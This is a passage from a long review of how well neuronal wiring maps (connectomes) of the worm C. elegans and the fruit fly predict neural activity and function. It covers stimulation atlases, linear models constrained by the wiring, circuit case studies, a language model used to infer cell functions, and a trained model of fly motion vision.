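Many biologists hailed the 1986 map as a blueprint for the flow of signals, as The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* recounts. The map was nearly complete, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a large gap in the ventral cord, the worm's rough equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier attempts to fill the gap had assumed, without good reason, that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

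The map was most useful for finding small circuits. Besides the touch circuit, it helped biologists understand reversals, in which a worm stops crawling forward and backs away. Three pairs of interneurons (AVA, AVD and AVE) control backward crawling, and a fourth pair, AVB, promotes forward crawling.

Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, used the map to study how a worm steers towards salt. They searched the map for routes from the neurons that detect chemicals to the motor neurons of the neck, and pruned the result to a small circuit. They then used an evolutionary algorithm to find values of the unknown physiological parameters that made a simulated worm steer well. This produced many solutions, some of which worked in different ways, so Izquierdo and Beer proposed experiments to tell them apart.

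Nobody has done the same for the whole animal. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) notes that the map could not predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour. In *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, Emmons (2024) writes that the functions of many neurons are still unknown, and uses newer, more complete maps to suggest what some of them do.

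In 2021 a colour-coded atlas of the worm's cells let researchers identify neurons in whole-brain recordings. They checked whether connected neurons tended to be active together and found no correlation between connections and joint activity. Eviatar Yemini, who led that work, told The Transmitter that some colleagues could not believe the result, while others saw it as a natural distinction between hardware and software. Another team replicated the result the following year.

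Correlated activity is an imperfect measure of signalling, though. The activity of two unconnected neurons can rise and fall together because a third drives both, and a strong connection won't show up in a recording if the sending neuron stays inactive. A better test is to activate one neuron and see which others respond.

### Activating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein that activates the cell. The neurons also carried an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium inside the cell rises, as it does during activity. They recorded from 113 immobilised, awake worms for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they aimed a pulse of light, lasting a third to half a second, at a single neuron and recorded the activity of the rest with a microscope.

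Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. They call these pairs functionally connected, whether the signal travels through one synapse or several. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond, and many pairs passed neither test.

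Some of the results fit the wiring. Neurons with a direct connection were the most likely to respond to each other, and the chance of a response fell as the shortest route between two neurons got longer. Activating one of the AVE neurons excited an AVA neuron, as their many synapses and gap junctions would suggest. But in a large fraction of directly connected pairs, activating one neuron reliably produced no response in the other.

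Synapse counts describe only direct connections, but a response can arrive by any route, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network for a fairer comparison. They set the connection strengths from synapse counts, estimated signs from gene expression, made common assumptions about timing, and activated the simulated neurons one by one. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the simulation failed to predict the size of each response. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time, was below zero.

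The researchers then let the strengths and signs of the connections vary to fit the measurements, but added no connections that were absent from the map. Agreement improved but remained poor.

Randi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison tests the simulation's assumptions as well as the wiring. The worms were also unusual, because their added genes slowed them to about a seventh of normal crawling speed. The same neuron could respond differently from trial to trial, sometimes with the opposite sign. But the team did not need a simulation to find that some pairs with direct synapses were unresponsive, or that some pairs responded strongly where the map shows hardly any route between them.

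Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts alone predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and a model built from the measured responses did best.

### Signals that bypass the synapses

One reason for the mismatch is extrasynaptic signalling. Neurons store neuropeptides, and monoamines such as dopamine, in packets called dense-core vesicles, and worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* have trouble releasing the contents of these packets. Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment on 18 of these mutants and found a smaller proportion of functional connections. The mutants' responses also agreed better with the anatomical simulation, though still not well.

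The clearest example is the neuron RID, whose outgoing synapses are few and weak. Activating it in ordinary worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. The shortest routes from RID to these neurons were two or three steps long and relied on single synapses that appeared in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or vanished. All three types also have receptors for peptides that RID makes, so peptides are a much more likely explanation than an overlooked connection.

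To find other cases, the team looked for pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms and reliably unresponsive in mutants. Positive evidence of no response was important because, with only 18 mutants, the team could easily miss a real response. Fifty-three pairs qualified, but the true number is probably higher because the search would miss pairs that communicate by both peptides and synapses. Signals between the 53 pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some took less than a second, although biologists usually think neuropeptides act slowly.

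Gene expression suggests that many more such signals are possible. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps them using 92 pairings in which a peptide activated a receptor at low concentrations in laboratory tests. It draws a link from one neuron to another if the first makes the peptide, the second makes the receptor, and both have fibres in the same bundle. The map contains 34 per cent of all possible links, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. If peptides can spread throughout a body region, the figure rises to 44 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of the peptide links in the stricter version join neurons that also share a chemical synapse.

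Monoamines show a similar pattern. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) report that the two neurons that release tyramine synapse onto 20 others, while 114 neurons have receptors for it. Only 7 are in both groups. Across all the monoamines, 96 per cent of the possible links had no matching synapse or gap junction.

A link in these maps shows only that a signal could pass. Randi and colleagues' strict test certainly missed some real responses, but 6 per cent is so far below 34 per cent that most peptide links probably have little effect in the half-minute after a brief pulse. They may still matter over longer periods, or when the animal is hungry or asleep.

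### Comparing the shape of the two networks

The wiring and the signalling might share a broad organisation even if individual connections differ. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this on the 188 neurons of the head (*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, 2024; published in *PRX Life*, 2025). Their anatomical network had 3,250 connections, and their signalling network, taken from Randi and colleagues' measurements, had 1,151.

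They sorted the neurons in each network into communities, using a method related to the one Jonas and Kording had used on the chip. The wiring split into 20 communities and the signalling into 6. The two groupings scored 0.105 on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they overlap no more than chance. Forcing both networks to have the same number of communities made the agreement worse.

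The exception was the pharynx, the muscular organ the worm uses to feed. Its neurons make only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, and they formed their own community in both networks. Even so, they exchanged signals with the rest of the head far more than their isolation in the wiring would suggest.

A neuron's number of anatomical connections correlated only weakly with its number of functional ones (r = 0.22). The anatomical and functional networks each had a core of highly connected neurons that also connected densely to one another, but only the two AVE neurons belonged to both cores. Synapses run mostly from sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons, but the measured signals showed no clear preference for that direction.

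Uneven sampling may account for some of this. Neurons measured more often tended to have more functional connections (r = 0.71), although Dvali and colleagues found that the core neurons had more connections than sampling could explain. Stimulating neurons one at a time may also miss what anatomical hubs do. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites imaging experiments in which hubs in the wiring were closely related to correlations across the brain, and inhibiting several hubs at once disrupted those correlations.

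### Why a connected pair can look unconnected

Two maps can disagree even when every signal travels along a synapse. Suppose neuron P excites Q, and Q excites R, each passing on half of its activity. P also inhibits R directly, with a strength of 0.25. The effect on R of activating P, added up over time, is

0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0

P has a synapse onto R, yet R shows no average response. Without that synapse, R would respond to P with a strength of 0.25 despite having no direct connection to it. Someone comparing the wiring with the responses would record an error in both cases, though the wiring diagram is correct and no peptide is involved.

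In a larger network, let A be the table of direct influences, with a zero wherever there is no synapse. As long as activity eventually dies away, the table of total responses is

T = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on. T can have large entries almost anywhere, including where A has zeros. Comparing maps means checking whether the pattern of A resembles the pattern of T, and there is no general reason why it should. The alternative is to keep the zeros in A, treat its other entries as unknown, and look for values that reproduce the measured activity. If the zeros are in the wrong places, a good fit should be hard to find.

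### Fitting activity on the known wiring

Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) took this approach in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, using the recordings from Randi and colleagues' experiment, which Leifer had also led. Their model is linear, like the example above, with random noise. In the model, one neuron can influence another directly only if the connectome contains a synapse between them, and the strength and sign of that influence are fitted to the recordings.

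The researchers tested the model on worms left out of the fitting. Its predictions matched the neurons' responses to stimulation 92 per cent as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model also accounted for responses between neurons that aren't directly connected, through signals passing via other neurons. Given the activity of only some neurons, it predicted the activity of the others.

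A model with the same number of connections in scrambled positions did much worse. So did one with no wiring constraint, according to The Transmitter. The unconstrained model can use every connection in the real worm, but it also has many more connection strengths to estimate from noisy data. In the version of the head wiring that Dvali and colleagues used, only 9 per cent of the possible connections exist. The scrambled model has equally few strengths to estimate, so the advantage of the real wiring must come from which neurons it connects.

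This result is far better than that of the 2023 fit, which also used the known wiring and adjustable strengths. The earlier fit relied on simplifying assumptions about the dynamics and was also scored more strictly. Randi and colleagues compared their predictions with perfect agreement, whereas the 92 per cent is relative to how well the worms agree with one another. For example, if responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, a model scoring 92 per cent would have a correlation of 0.46. That is close to the best possible with such data, but it leaves much of an individual worm's activity unexplained.

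Adding connections absent from the connectome did not improve the predictions. Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires", which is hard to reconcile with RID unless cases like it are uncommon. Creamer said that wireless signalling may still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between animals could hide some of it.

The model could also represent the effects of peptides as signals passing through chains of synapses. Worm neurons are so densely connected that some chain links almost any two of them, and fitting the model can strengthen that chain. Responses in the *unc-31* mutants could reveal such errors, because a signal that really travels through synapses should mostly survive the mutation. The biologist Hannes Buelow, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that researchers can't tell where the causal relationship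 in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on part of the sensory system, where biologists already understand some of the pathways.

A single set of strengths also averages over different circumstances. Yezerets and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* that a worm can learn within a minute-long trial. They argue that functional maps averaged over many trials describe the general roles of groups of neurons but cannot explain how behaviour changes over seconds or minutes.

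### A model of reversals

Other researchers have applied the same strategy to a smaller circuit. For *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) modelled 15 neurons involved in switching between forward and backward crawling, including AVA, AVB, AVD and AVE. Another 112 neurons supplied input, which the researchers copied from recordings instead of simulating. The activity x of each core neuron follows

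τ · dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(0, xⱼ)

The function f describes what the neuron does by itself. The middle term represents gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level of activity. The researchers took the relative strengths of these junctions, W, from the connectome. The last term represents chemical synapses. The connectome determines which entries of A are zero, and the researchers estimated the others, including their signs, from 22 recordings of whole-brain activity.

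The model switches between forward and reversal states at irregular intervals, much as real worms do, and reproduces detailed statistics of the neurons' activity. It also suggests that gap junctions and synapses play different roles in the switching. This is weaker evidence about the wiring than Creamer and colleagues' result, because Morrison and Young fitted the model to recordings that already contained the switching. Based on measurements of real neurons, they also chose an f that gives each model neuron two stable states, one of high and one of low activity, even without input. Some of the circuit's behaviour may therefore come from that choice rather than from the wiring.

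Morrison and Young left out two neuron types with strong connections to the circuit, PVC and DVA, because the recordings did not include them. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) describes a similar problem at the scale of the entire worm, where existing datasets are too small and come from too many different animals to support a full model.

### From activity back to wiring

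If activity depends on wiring, we should be able to recover some of the wiring from activity. Kinger, Bertram and colleagues tried this with 21 recordings of worms in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), using a method that was given no anatomy. The method estimates how strongly each neuron's activity influences another's a quarter of a second later, then at longer delays. At each delay, it accounts for the activity in between so that it doesn't count a signal passing through several steps as a slow direct one.

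The inferred connections matched independent connectomes better than those inferred by existing methods. An unrecorded neuron can still produce a false connection, for instance by driving two recorded ones. But the agreement is evidence that the wiring has a detectable effect on ordinary activity, even though simple correlations between neurons had not shown it.

### Tasks and bodies

Some researchers have instead asked whether the worm's wiring is good at computing. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) kept the connections of a simulated worm network fixed and trained only a small added network to read answers from its activity. On tasks inspired by neuroscience, randomised networks of the same size often outperformed the real wiring. The results depended heavily on how the network was set up and which version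 of the connectome it used.

This is consistent with Creamer and colleagues' finding that scrambled wiring does worse. They tested whether the wiring helps to predict what a worm's neurons do, while Nichele's test was whether it helps with tasks that a worm may never face. The worm's nervous system was under no evolutionary pressure to be a good general-purpose computer.

Realistic behaviour can be an even less reliable test. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. Sensory signals from the body entered the worm network, and an artificial neural network learned to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot have contained instructions for walking, and the trained network must have supplied much of what was missing.

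## Functions worked out from fly wiring and then tested

Fly researchers often use a small circuit's connections to predict what it does, then test the prediction by recording from its cells or switching them on and off. *Linking structure and function* (2025), a comment in *Nature Methods*, argues that fly connectomes already show that function can be predicted from structure. In many of the best-known examples, though, physiologists had found the function first. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how recordings showed that a neuron called DNa02 drives sharp turns, and the connectome then helped explain why. Seung (2024) points out in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* that physiology also came first for motion detection and the fly's internal compass. Seung wanted to do something harder and predict what cells do before anyone had recorded from them.

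### Dm3: strips that suggest edge detectors

The optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain behind each eye, has about 40,000 neurons. Physiologists had recorded the visual responses of fewer than a fifth of its roughly 200 internal cell types. Nobody had recorded those of Dm3 cells, which were discovered in 1970. Biologists had split them into two types by 2015, and the connectome revealed a third.

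A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of facets, and the optic lobe repeats this grid, with one copy of certain cell types for each facet. One of these types, Tm1, provides the strongest input to Dm3. For each of 1,273 Dm3 cells, Seung marked on the grid which Tm1 cells connect to it and through how many synapses. The marks typically formed a strip about four times as long as it was wide. The strips of each of the three Dm3 types ran along a different one of the grid's three axes.

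Earlier recordings had shown that each Tm1 cell responds to a small spot about one facet wide. If a Dm3 cell adds up its Tm1 inputs, it should respond more to a dark bar lying along its strip, which drives many of them, than to one lying across it, which drives only a few. Seung therefore predicted that each Dm3 type prefers edges or bars in one orientation.

Each Dm3 type connects mainly to the other two and to one of three TmY types, whose strips run roughly at right angles to its own. Dm3 cells probably inhibit their targets, so an edge in one orientation should suppress the cells that detect another. TmY cells probably excite their targets, which are mostly cells of the same type, and this could help them follow a contour across a faint stretch. Theorists had proposed both arrangements for the visual cortex of mammals decades earlier. Seung concluded that the six cell types belong to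 a circuit for seeing form. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes the same strips and right-angled connections in a second fly.

The wiring was less informative about the cells that TmY neurons connect to. One of these, LC10e, receives input from two TmY types in neighbouring parts of the visual field. It will respond to an edge in either orientation if its threshold is low, but only to both together if its threshold is high, which would make it a corner detector. A connectome does not include thresholds, so Seung only speculated that LC10e detects corners.

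The main test was *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025), which compared the recorded visual responses of 91 fly cell types with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation but "surprisingly poor" for the size of a cell's receptive field, the region of the visual scene to which it responds. Kyllmann and Keesey cite these recordings as verifying the hypothesis about Dm3.

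Seung had warned that the predicted receptive field sizes might be wrong. The predictions assumed that only direct input from Tm1 can activate a cell, and that longer routes only strengthen or weaken its response. If longer excitatory routes can activate the cell by themselves, its receptive field will be longer than its strip, and the predicted strengthening from beyond the ends of the strip will no longer be a separate effect. Poor predictions of size therefore cast more doubt on the ideas about following contours than on the preferred orientations. Recordings of this kind also can't show whether flies use these cells to recognise shapes; that would take behavioural experiments.

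### TuTuA: a switch between two visual pathways

Female flies sometimes fight, and a fighting fly has to keep track of its opponent. Earlier experiments had shown that activating neurons called aIPg makes females aggressive. In *Social state alters vision using three circuit mechanisms in Drosophila*, Schretter, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2024) used the connectome to study how aIPg changes what a fly sees. They focused on two types of neuron, LC10a and LC10c, which carry visual information to the central brain. LC10a responds to moving objects that look about as large as a nearby fly. LC10c has mostly different inputs, about 30 per cent of which come from cells directly downstream of the colour-vision receptors.

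On each side of the brain, two TuTuA neurons connect to the output ends of these pathways. TuTuA_1 makes 98 per cent of its LC10 synapses onto LC10c, and TuTuA_2 makes 98 per cent of its LC10 synapses onto LC10a. Both neurons release glutamate, which is probably inhibitory at these synapses. The aIPg neurons excite TuTuA_1 and, through an intermediate cell, inhibit TuTuA_2. An aggressive state should therefore weaken LC10c's signals and strengthen LC10a's.

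LC10a also excites TuTuA_1, which inhibits LC10c, and LC10c excites TuTuA_2, which inhibits LC10a. Each pathway can thus suppress the other, the pattern Bechtel and Shagrir gave as an example of a switch.

Schretter and colleagues confirmed several of the connections by recording from the cells. Stimulating aIPg for two milliseconds excited TuTuA_1 and inhibited TuTuA_2. They then watched groups of five to eight females. Silencing TuTuA_1 while aIPg was active briefly reduced aggression, and activating TuTuA_2 reduced it for as long as the stimulation lasted. Silencing TuTuA_2 increased aggression even without activating aIPg. All three results fit the predicted switch.

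Earlier work had shown that courtship in males amplifies LC10a's responses but not LC10c's, so the team knew roughly what effect to look for. The connectome supplied a mechanism and led to a prediction about males. When a male began to chase a moving dot as if it were a female, TuTuA_1 became more active and TuTuA_2 less active. Neither had responded to the dot when the male was only looking at it. Each measurement came from only four or five courting males.

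It is less clear that the circuit switches completely from one pathway to the other. The recordings showed that LC10a excites TuTuA_2 as well as TuTuA_1, so it partly drives its own inhibitor. Schretter and colleagues suggest that this feedback may regulate the strength of the inhibition, and write that some features of the circuit "cannot be fully understood from the connectome alone".

### AN08B098: eight cells that affect escape

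When something threatens a fly, a pair of neurons called the giant fibres carries a signal from the brain to the nerve cord and makes the fly jump. Their dendrites are in the brain and their axons are in the cord, so any synapse onto them within the cord must be on an axon. Such synapses can block or strengthen a signal already on its way.

*The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* (Ceballos, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) counted the axon-to-axon synapses onto all 1,314 neurons that descend from the brain in a map of a male fly's nerve cord. The median neuron received them from one cell, but the giant fibres received them from 97, although their axons hardly branch. Eight of the 97, a group called AN08B098, send an unusually large share of their output to the giant fibres. A simulation suggested that these eight would affect the escape circuit. Staining showed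 that they release acetylcholine, and activating them with light made the giant fibres more excitable.

This inference was simpler than the other two, since one would expect an excitatory neuron with many synapses onto a cell to excite it. The result was still not guaranteed, because many directly connected pairs of neurons in the worm showed no response. It also does not show what information the eight cells carry or when a fly uses them. The connectome was most useful for finding these cells among thousands of candidates. Physiologists already knew what the giant fibres do, and without that knowledge they could have inferred little about behaviour from the same connections.

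### The compass: a theory that came before the map

A group of neurons in the centre of the fly's brain tracks which way the animal is facing. The neurons form a ring, and each is most active when the fly faces a particular direction. At any moment a few neighbouring neurons are active, and this "bump" of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump persists in darkness.

Theorists worked out how a network could do this long before anyone had mapped the circuit. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) traces the idea of a self-sustaining bump to work by Amari (1977) and Zhang (1996), among others. In a simple version, if neuron i prefers heading θᵢ, the strength of the connection to it from neuron j is

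Wᵢⱼ = A cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) − B, with A > B > 0

Neurons with similar headings excite each other, and neurons with opposite headings inhibit each other. With suitable values of A and B, the active neurons keep one another active and silence the rest. The strength of a connection depends only on the difference between the two neurons' headings, so if the headings are evenly spaced, a bump of activity that is stable at one neuron is equally stable at any other. The ring can therefore store the last heading it received. Theorists call this network a ring attractor.

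The bump also has to move when the fly turns. Two other groups of neurons can move it by copying the bump and sending it back to the ring slightly displaced, one group clockwise and the other anticlockwise. While the fly stands still, the two groups balance each other. When it turns, one becomes more active and pushes the bump around. The ring adds up turning speed to get heading, much as the eye circuit adds up velocity to get position. The networks in the 2019 paper developed a similar ring and similar shifting neurons when trained to track heading.

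Biologists reconstructed the fly's circuit with electron microscopes and found connections suited to holding the bump, shifting it and tying it to visual landmarks. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) calculates the best pattern of input for moving a bump around a model ring, and the result closely matches the fly's two groups of neurons that shift the bump.

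The wiring fits the simple model less well in its details. The fly's connections are uneven, and in the model, extra excitation to one neuron would make the bump drift towards that neuron until the fly lost track of its heading. According to *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, earlier models relied on simplified designs incompatible with the connectome.

Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025), in *From Synapses to Dynamics*, tested whether the uneven wiring could still work. They kept the measured connections unchanged and used machine learning to estimate the missing gains, thresholds and time constants, with one set of values for each cell type. The network held a stable bump of activity and accurately tracked a range of turning speeds. The researchers could then delete cell types from the simulation to study what each contributes.

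This is good evidence that the real wiring can support a compass without careful adjustment of each neuron. It is weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the compass from the wiring, because the researchers already knew what the circuit does and could judge the model by whether it did that. The real wiring did hold a heading better than scrambled versions in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026). But such models may depend on small details of the map. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that discrepancies between reconstructions are enough to break trained models of the circuit.

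### What the researchers already knew

All of these inferences depended on knowing whether certain connections excite or inhibit. If glutamate excited the LC10 cells instead of inhibiting them, the same table of TuTuA's connections would lead to the opposite prediction, that aggression strengthens LC10c and weakens LC10a. Glutamate can have either effect in the fly, so its effect on these cells was uncertain until experiments addressed it.

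Researchers also needed to know what some of the neighbouring cells do. Without the recordings from Tm1, Seung would still have found three sets of strips, but would not have known what a Dm3 cell adds up along them. Garner, Kind and colleagues (2024), in *Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, had less information when they traced the visual inputs to the compass. They estimated which part of the scene each input covers from the positions of cells' dendrites and the known properties of cells further upstream. The inputs cover the upper part of the visual field more than the lower, which suggests that the compass uses cues in the sky. But Garner and colleagues write that predictions are hard to extend because nobody has recorded from most cell types in the optic lobe.

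The optic lobe's regular layout also helped. A cell's position in the grid corresponds to a direction in the outside world, and Seung could average over hundreds of cells of each type to reduce the effect of errors in the wiring diagram. TuTuA has neither advantage because it has only one cell of each type on each side of the brain. The interpretation of its circuit relied on what biologists already knew about aggression and LC10a.

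Researchers knew from theory which patterns to look for. Seung recognised the connections between Dm3 and TmY because theorists had proposed similar ones for the cortex, much as an engineer who knows about adders can find one in a chip. This partly answers the interpretation argument, because neuroscientists do have concepts that make sense of some wiring diagrams, mainly those of circuits that resemble ones they already understand.

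### Asking a language model what a cell does

In *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, Yin and Cardona (2026) tried to automate this use of prior knowledge for the roughly 9,000 cell types in the fly's brain. Their software searched the scientific literature, downloaded 1,966 relevant papers and extracted the known functions of 411 cell types. Lists compiled by experts brought the total to 488 types for testing the method.

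For each cell type, a language model received a list of its direct inputs and outputs, with their signs and strengths, and a summary of its indirect connections to sensory cells and to cells with known functions. This information included what those other cells do but left out any known function of the cell type itself. The model then described what the cell type computes and listed the connections that supported its answer.

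Yin and Cardona scored the answers with a second model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured how close each answer was to the published description of the same cell, and compared this with its average closeness to the descriptions of other cells. The median difference was 0.088, on a scale where 1 means identical. This gap is small but far too consistent across cell types to be chance. The same comparison between human and automated summaries of known functions gave a gap of only 0.125.

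The language model's answers might also have come from its training data. In one control, the researchers kept the name of the cell being tested but replaced all the others with dummy names and removed the known functions, and scores fell for 77 per cent of cell types. In another, they hid every name but kept the functions, and scores stayed close to the originals. So the model was not simply looking up a cell by its name, though it could still have identified a well-known circuit from the descriptions of its other cells.

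The scores are hard to interpret because poor answers can score fairly high. Given only a cell's name and its connections to unnamed partners, the model correctly described T4a, a much-studied cell, as detecting motion in one direction, and scored 0.55. It described CB0499, which helps a fly extend its mouthparts and feed, as a gate for decisions that favour the left side, and still scored 0.40. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they have not checked systematically whether similar scores mean matching functions. They also applied the method to six larger circuits, and the first description they print for each one concerns a fly looking for food. The similarity may reflect what fly biologists like to study as much as what the circuits do.

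The best evidence comes from a paper that appeared after the language model's release. On 20 June 2026, Yin and Cardona generated a set of answers. According to one, a visual neuron called LoVPN responds to objects mainly when there is little input from other senses, and LHPV6m1 is one of the cells that inhibit it. The next day, another group reported that LoVPN responds more strongly to light after a fly's antennae are removed, and that silencing LHPV6m1 improves visual learning. The match is striking, but it covers only one cell, and the results do not test the answer's claims about memory.

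### Predictions that fail

The predictions about Dm3, TuTuA and AN08B098 were at least partly correct, as were most of the tested predictions that Kyllmann and Keesey describe. These results may make the method look more reliable than it is. Schretter's and Ceballos's teams each published their predictions and tests together, so readers can't tell whether either team also had ideas that failed. There is no evidence that either team hid anything, but researchers can easily blame a failed prediction on a wrong sign or a missing gap junction, and may see little reason to publish it.

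Other predictions have not yet been decisively tested. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a visual neuron, LT52, whose connections suggest that it stops a fly from steering towards its own leg while grooming. Recordings showed that it responds to the fly's movements, but nobody has yet switched it off to see whether the fly steers towards its leg. Currier and Clandinin note that many hypotheses based on connectomes have never been compared with recordings. Their study covered 91 cell types and reported failures as well as successes, so it is probably a better guide to how often such predictions work than any single case.

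Publishing predictions before the experiments, as Seung did, makes failures harder to overlook. Yin and Cardona have posted their descriptions of all of the roughly 9,000 cell types, so other researchers can check them as new recordings appear. Many of the descriptions are too vague to be clearly wrong. But for whole circuits, Yin and Cardona also asked the language model to propose an experiment, predict the direction of the result and give the outcome that would prove the prediction wrong.

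## Fly vision: wiring combined with a known task

Seung's prediction about Dm3 cells rested mainly on one strong input and its layout. When dozens of cell types excite and inhibit one another, nobody can tell what each cell does just by inspecting the connections. Lappalainen and colleagues simulated one such circuit, the motion pathways of the fly's visual system, and found values for the unknown quantities by training the simulation to detect motion. They kept recordings from real neurons out of the training, then compared the simulated neurons' activity with those recordings.

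Biologists already knew a great deal about how flies see motion. The T4 and T5 neurons are the first in the visual pathway to respond more to one direction of motion than to others. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, labelled a to d, and each subtype responds most strongly to a different direction. T4c cells, for example, respond most strongly to upward motion.

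### From 64 cell types to 734 unknowns

The team did not have a map of a whole optic lobe, so they combined reconstructions of smaller pieces. One piece covered seven columns, the repeating units that correspond to the facets of the eye. They assumed every column has the same wiring and arranged 721 copies in a hexagonal grid. The resulting network has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

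Each neuron follows a version of the rate equation that uses voltage V instead of firing rate, because many of these cells do not fire spikes:

τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

R is the voltage at which the neuron rests without input. The light signal e reaches only the photoreceptors. The function f passes on positive voltages and replaces negative ones with zero. The synapse counts n come from the reconstructions. Most of the signs s come from gene expression data, and the researchers guessed the rest.

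That leaves τ, R and the strength of one synapse, w. All neurons of a type share one τ and one R, and all connections from one type to another share one w. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five, but five synapses from a Tm3 cell could be stronger or weaker than five from an Mi1 cell. The model has 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 unknowns. (One very large cell type, CT1, counts twice because its parts in different layers act almost independently.)

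Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many numbers they would have had to estimate with less information:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Unknowns |
|---|---|
| Any neuron can connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column has the same cells and wiring | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach at most five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of cell types in the connectome connect | About 55,000 |
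| Synapse counts give relative strengths within each pair | 734 |

### Training on an animated film

The team trained the network on 23 sequences from *Sintel*, an animated film for which researchers know exactly how every point in the picture moves from frame to frame. They converted the sequences into patterns of brightness across the 721 columns. For each moment, the network had to estimate optic flow, which is the direction and speed of motion at each point.

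The fly's neurons do not output arrows, so a second, artificial network, the decoder, translated the activity of 34 cell types into them. Detecting motion requires comparing an image with an earlier one, and the decoder received the activity at only one instant, so the simulated fly neurons had to make that comparison. But the decoder had 7,427 adjustable numbers, ten times as many as the fly network.

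At each training step, the software calculated how a small change in each number in both sets would affect the error, then adjusted them all slightly to reduce it. After about 250,000 steps, the networks could estimate motion in clips they had not trained on. The researchers repeated the process 50 times with different random details because they expected more than one set of values to work.

### What the models predicted correctly

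Lappalainen and colleagues compared the trained models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light or to dark. Guessing would be correct for about 16 of them. The median prediction of the 50 models was correct for all 32, and the model with the lowest error on the motion task was correct for 30.

The models as a group also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and that the main inputs to both do not detect motion. The predictions were less accurate for T5, which in many models also responded to bright edges.

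In the models with the lowest task error, T4c cells worked much like the real T4c cells physiologists had studied. Mi1 and Tm3 cells excite T4c from the middle of its small patch of the visual field, and Mi4 cells inhibit it from above after a short delay. When a bright edge moves up, the excitation arrives before the inhibition, and T4c responds. When the edge moves down, it reaches the Mi4 cells first, so their delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it.

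The researchers also silenced some of these inputs in the simulation and reported the results in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. As in real flies, T4c stopped responding without Mi1, responded less without Tm3, and was unaffected by the loss of Mi9. Without Mi4, the simulated response lasted too long, which experimenters had not seen in flies.

### What the wiring and the training each contributed

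To find out which information mattered, Lappalainen and colleagues built more sets of models, leaving some information out. In one set they kept all the wiring and signs but gave the 734 unknowns random values and trained only the decoder. These models still accurately predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but not which cells detect motion or in which direction.

The perfect score on light and dark preferences is therefore evidence about the wiring and the signs of the connections, not the training. This is probably because following the signs through the circuit often predicts a cell's preference, whatever the exact connection strengths. For example, a cell that photoreceptors inhibit will tend to prefer dark, and a cell that it inhibits in turn will tend to prefer light.

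Motion detection depends on timing and on where each input comes from, so it needed more information:

| Prediction | Information the models needed |
|---|---|
| Whether a cell prefers light or dark | Which cell types connect, and the signs |
| How strongly T4 and T5 favour one direction | Which individual cells connect, and training |
| Which direction they favour | Which individual cells connect, synapse counts, signs, and training |

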